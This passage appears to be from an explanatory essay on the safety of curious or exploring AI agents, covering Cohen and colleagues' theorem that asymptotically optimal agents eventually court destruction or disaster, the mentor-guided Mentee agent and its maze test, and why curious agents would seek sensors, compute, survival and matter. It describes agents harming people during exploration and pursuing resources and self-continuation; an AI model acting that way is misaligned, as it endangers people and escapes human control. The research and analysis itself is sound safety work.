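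Their theorem applies to strongly asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard by doing as well as it can there. But agents must meet the standard in every computable environment.

The theorem also needs a condition that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this condition, any event will eventually either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues count losing that ability as incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of power before it could no longer reach any situation that might destroy it.

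A lever illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent has pulled it ten times and nothing good has happened. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the eleventh pull brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never pulls again would fall far short of the optimum in that environment, so it has to pull again. The same reasoning then applies to the twelfth pull, so the agent keeps trying everything, without end. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

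The proof applies to the agent's own destruction and to any other disaster that would show up in its observations, including one that harms only people.

The theorem is about infinite time and doesn't estimate how soon the disaster comes. It also doesn't apply to agents that give up on asymptotic optimality. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful. Hutter's AIXI behaves in much the same way. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the risky action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1%, and the agent does better never to try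 again.

The theorem is about agents that maximize reward, so it also doesn't directly cover an agent that seeks only knowledge. KL-KSA tries to avoid traps, but it can avoid only the ones it has learned to expect.

### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more information about the world and the mentor's behavior it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

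Mentee provably ends up doing at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Both results depend on Mentee having a finite amount to learn. If it always expected to gain some fixed amount of information by asking, it would keep asking and eventually gain more information than there is to learn, which is impossible. The proofs also assume that Mentee's planning horizon doesn't grow without limit, and that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers.

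Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 maze where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that deducts 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than all three and its mentor, while handing control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

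This remedy is only as safe as the mentor, whom Cohen and colleagues compare to a parent who lets a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Mentee can also walk into a trap when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly concludes from experience that some action is safe. And it may never discover good things that its mentor wouldn't try. When a person can recognize dangerous actions, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the agent explore and have the person veto those actions. They prefer Mentee for complicated environments, where a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and couldn't identify it as dangerous.

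The maze experiment is evidence that the danger arises in finite time, at least where traps are common. Most experiments with curiosity bonuses can't test for this danger because mistakes in them do no lasting harm. A game, for example, restarts when the player dies. When Dai and colleagues gave language models a curiosity bonus in 2025, they measured accuracy and confidence on mathematics problems, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. Better results on such tests don't show that a bonus would be safe for an agent with access to a laboratory or a power grid.

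### Curiosity alongside other goals

Alexander thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the only one. If an agent adds a curiosity reward with weight β to its other reward, it will run an experiment when β times the expected curiosity reward exceeds the other reward it expects to lose. Halving β halves the harm to its other goals that it will accept for a given experiment, but it will still accept some.

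Giving curiosity a small weight offers more protection when the agent seeks information gain than when it seeks compression progress. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and values each bit of information gain at 0.01 points. It can expect at most 10 points from curiosity over its lifetime, so it will never adopt a plan that it expects to reduce its other reward by more than 10 points in total. Compression progress has no such limit. With the same weight, an agent that gains a million bits each time it encrypts data and reveals the key would value each round at 10,000 points. For both kinds of curiosity, the weight protects people only if the agent's other reward counts harm to them. If that reward is a factory's output, injuring someone doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless production stops.

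An agent can also be curious without a bonus. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes that people mostly want the truth because it helps them make useful predictions, though a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them anyway. An agent that values knowledge only as a means, such as AIXI, will stop exploring when it no longer expects the knowledge to be useful. A bonus keeps it exploring past that point. Schmidhuber wants built-in curiosity for this extra exploration, which is also the source of the additional risk.

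Inq, an agent Cohen and colleagues introduced a year before their theorem, lies between the two. It pursues reward, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes how curiosity distracts it, making it more likely to explore when it expects to learn a lot. The distraction fades as Inq learns, but it is enough to make Inq asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to it. Inq was one of the three agents that fell into traps in the maze.

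### Why a curious agent would want resources

Almost any curious agent would benefit from more sensors, which give it more to observe, and from surviving, which gives it more time to learn. A realistic one would also benefit from more memory and computing power, because it could then find patterns that had been too hard for it. To conclude that it would pursue these things, we must also assume that it can plan well enough to see how they would help.

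Schmidhuber agrees with his critics about this. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the matter and energy is, to build more and bigger AIs. His 2017 essay describes self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond. In his September 2026 note on self-improving AI, he argues that full self-improvement will require self-improving physical hardware as well as self-improving software. That month he became chief scientific adviser to the Tokyo company Sakana AI, where he will be involved in a lab devoted to self-improvement. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can live safely beside machines that expand this way.

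In a world with a finite amount to learn, the reward from information gain fades, but the drive to learn need not weaken if the agent has no other goals. Each further bit about the unknown coin takes about four times as many tosses in total, so ten more bits take about a million times as many. An agent that cares only about knowledge has nothing better to do with its resources than keep tossing, and it has a reason to get more resources. If it also has other goals, it turns to them once they are a better use of its resources than the next bit, and from then on how it treats people depends on those goals.
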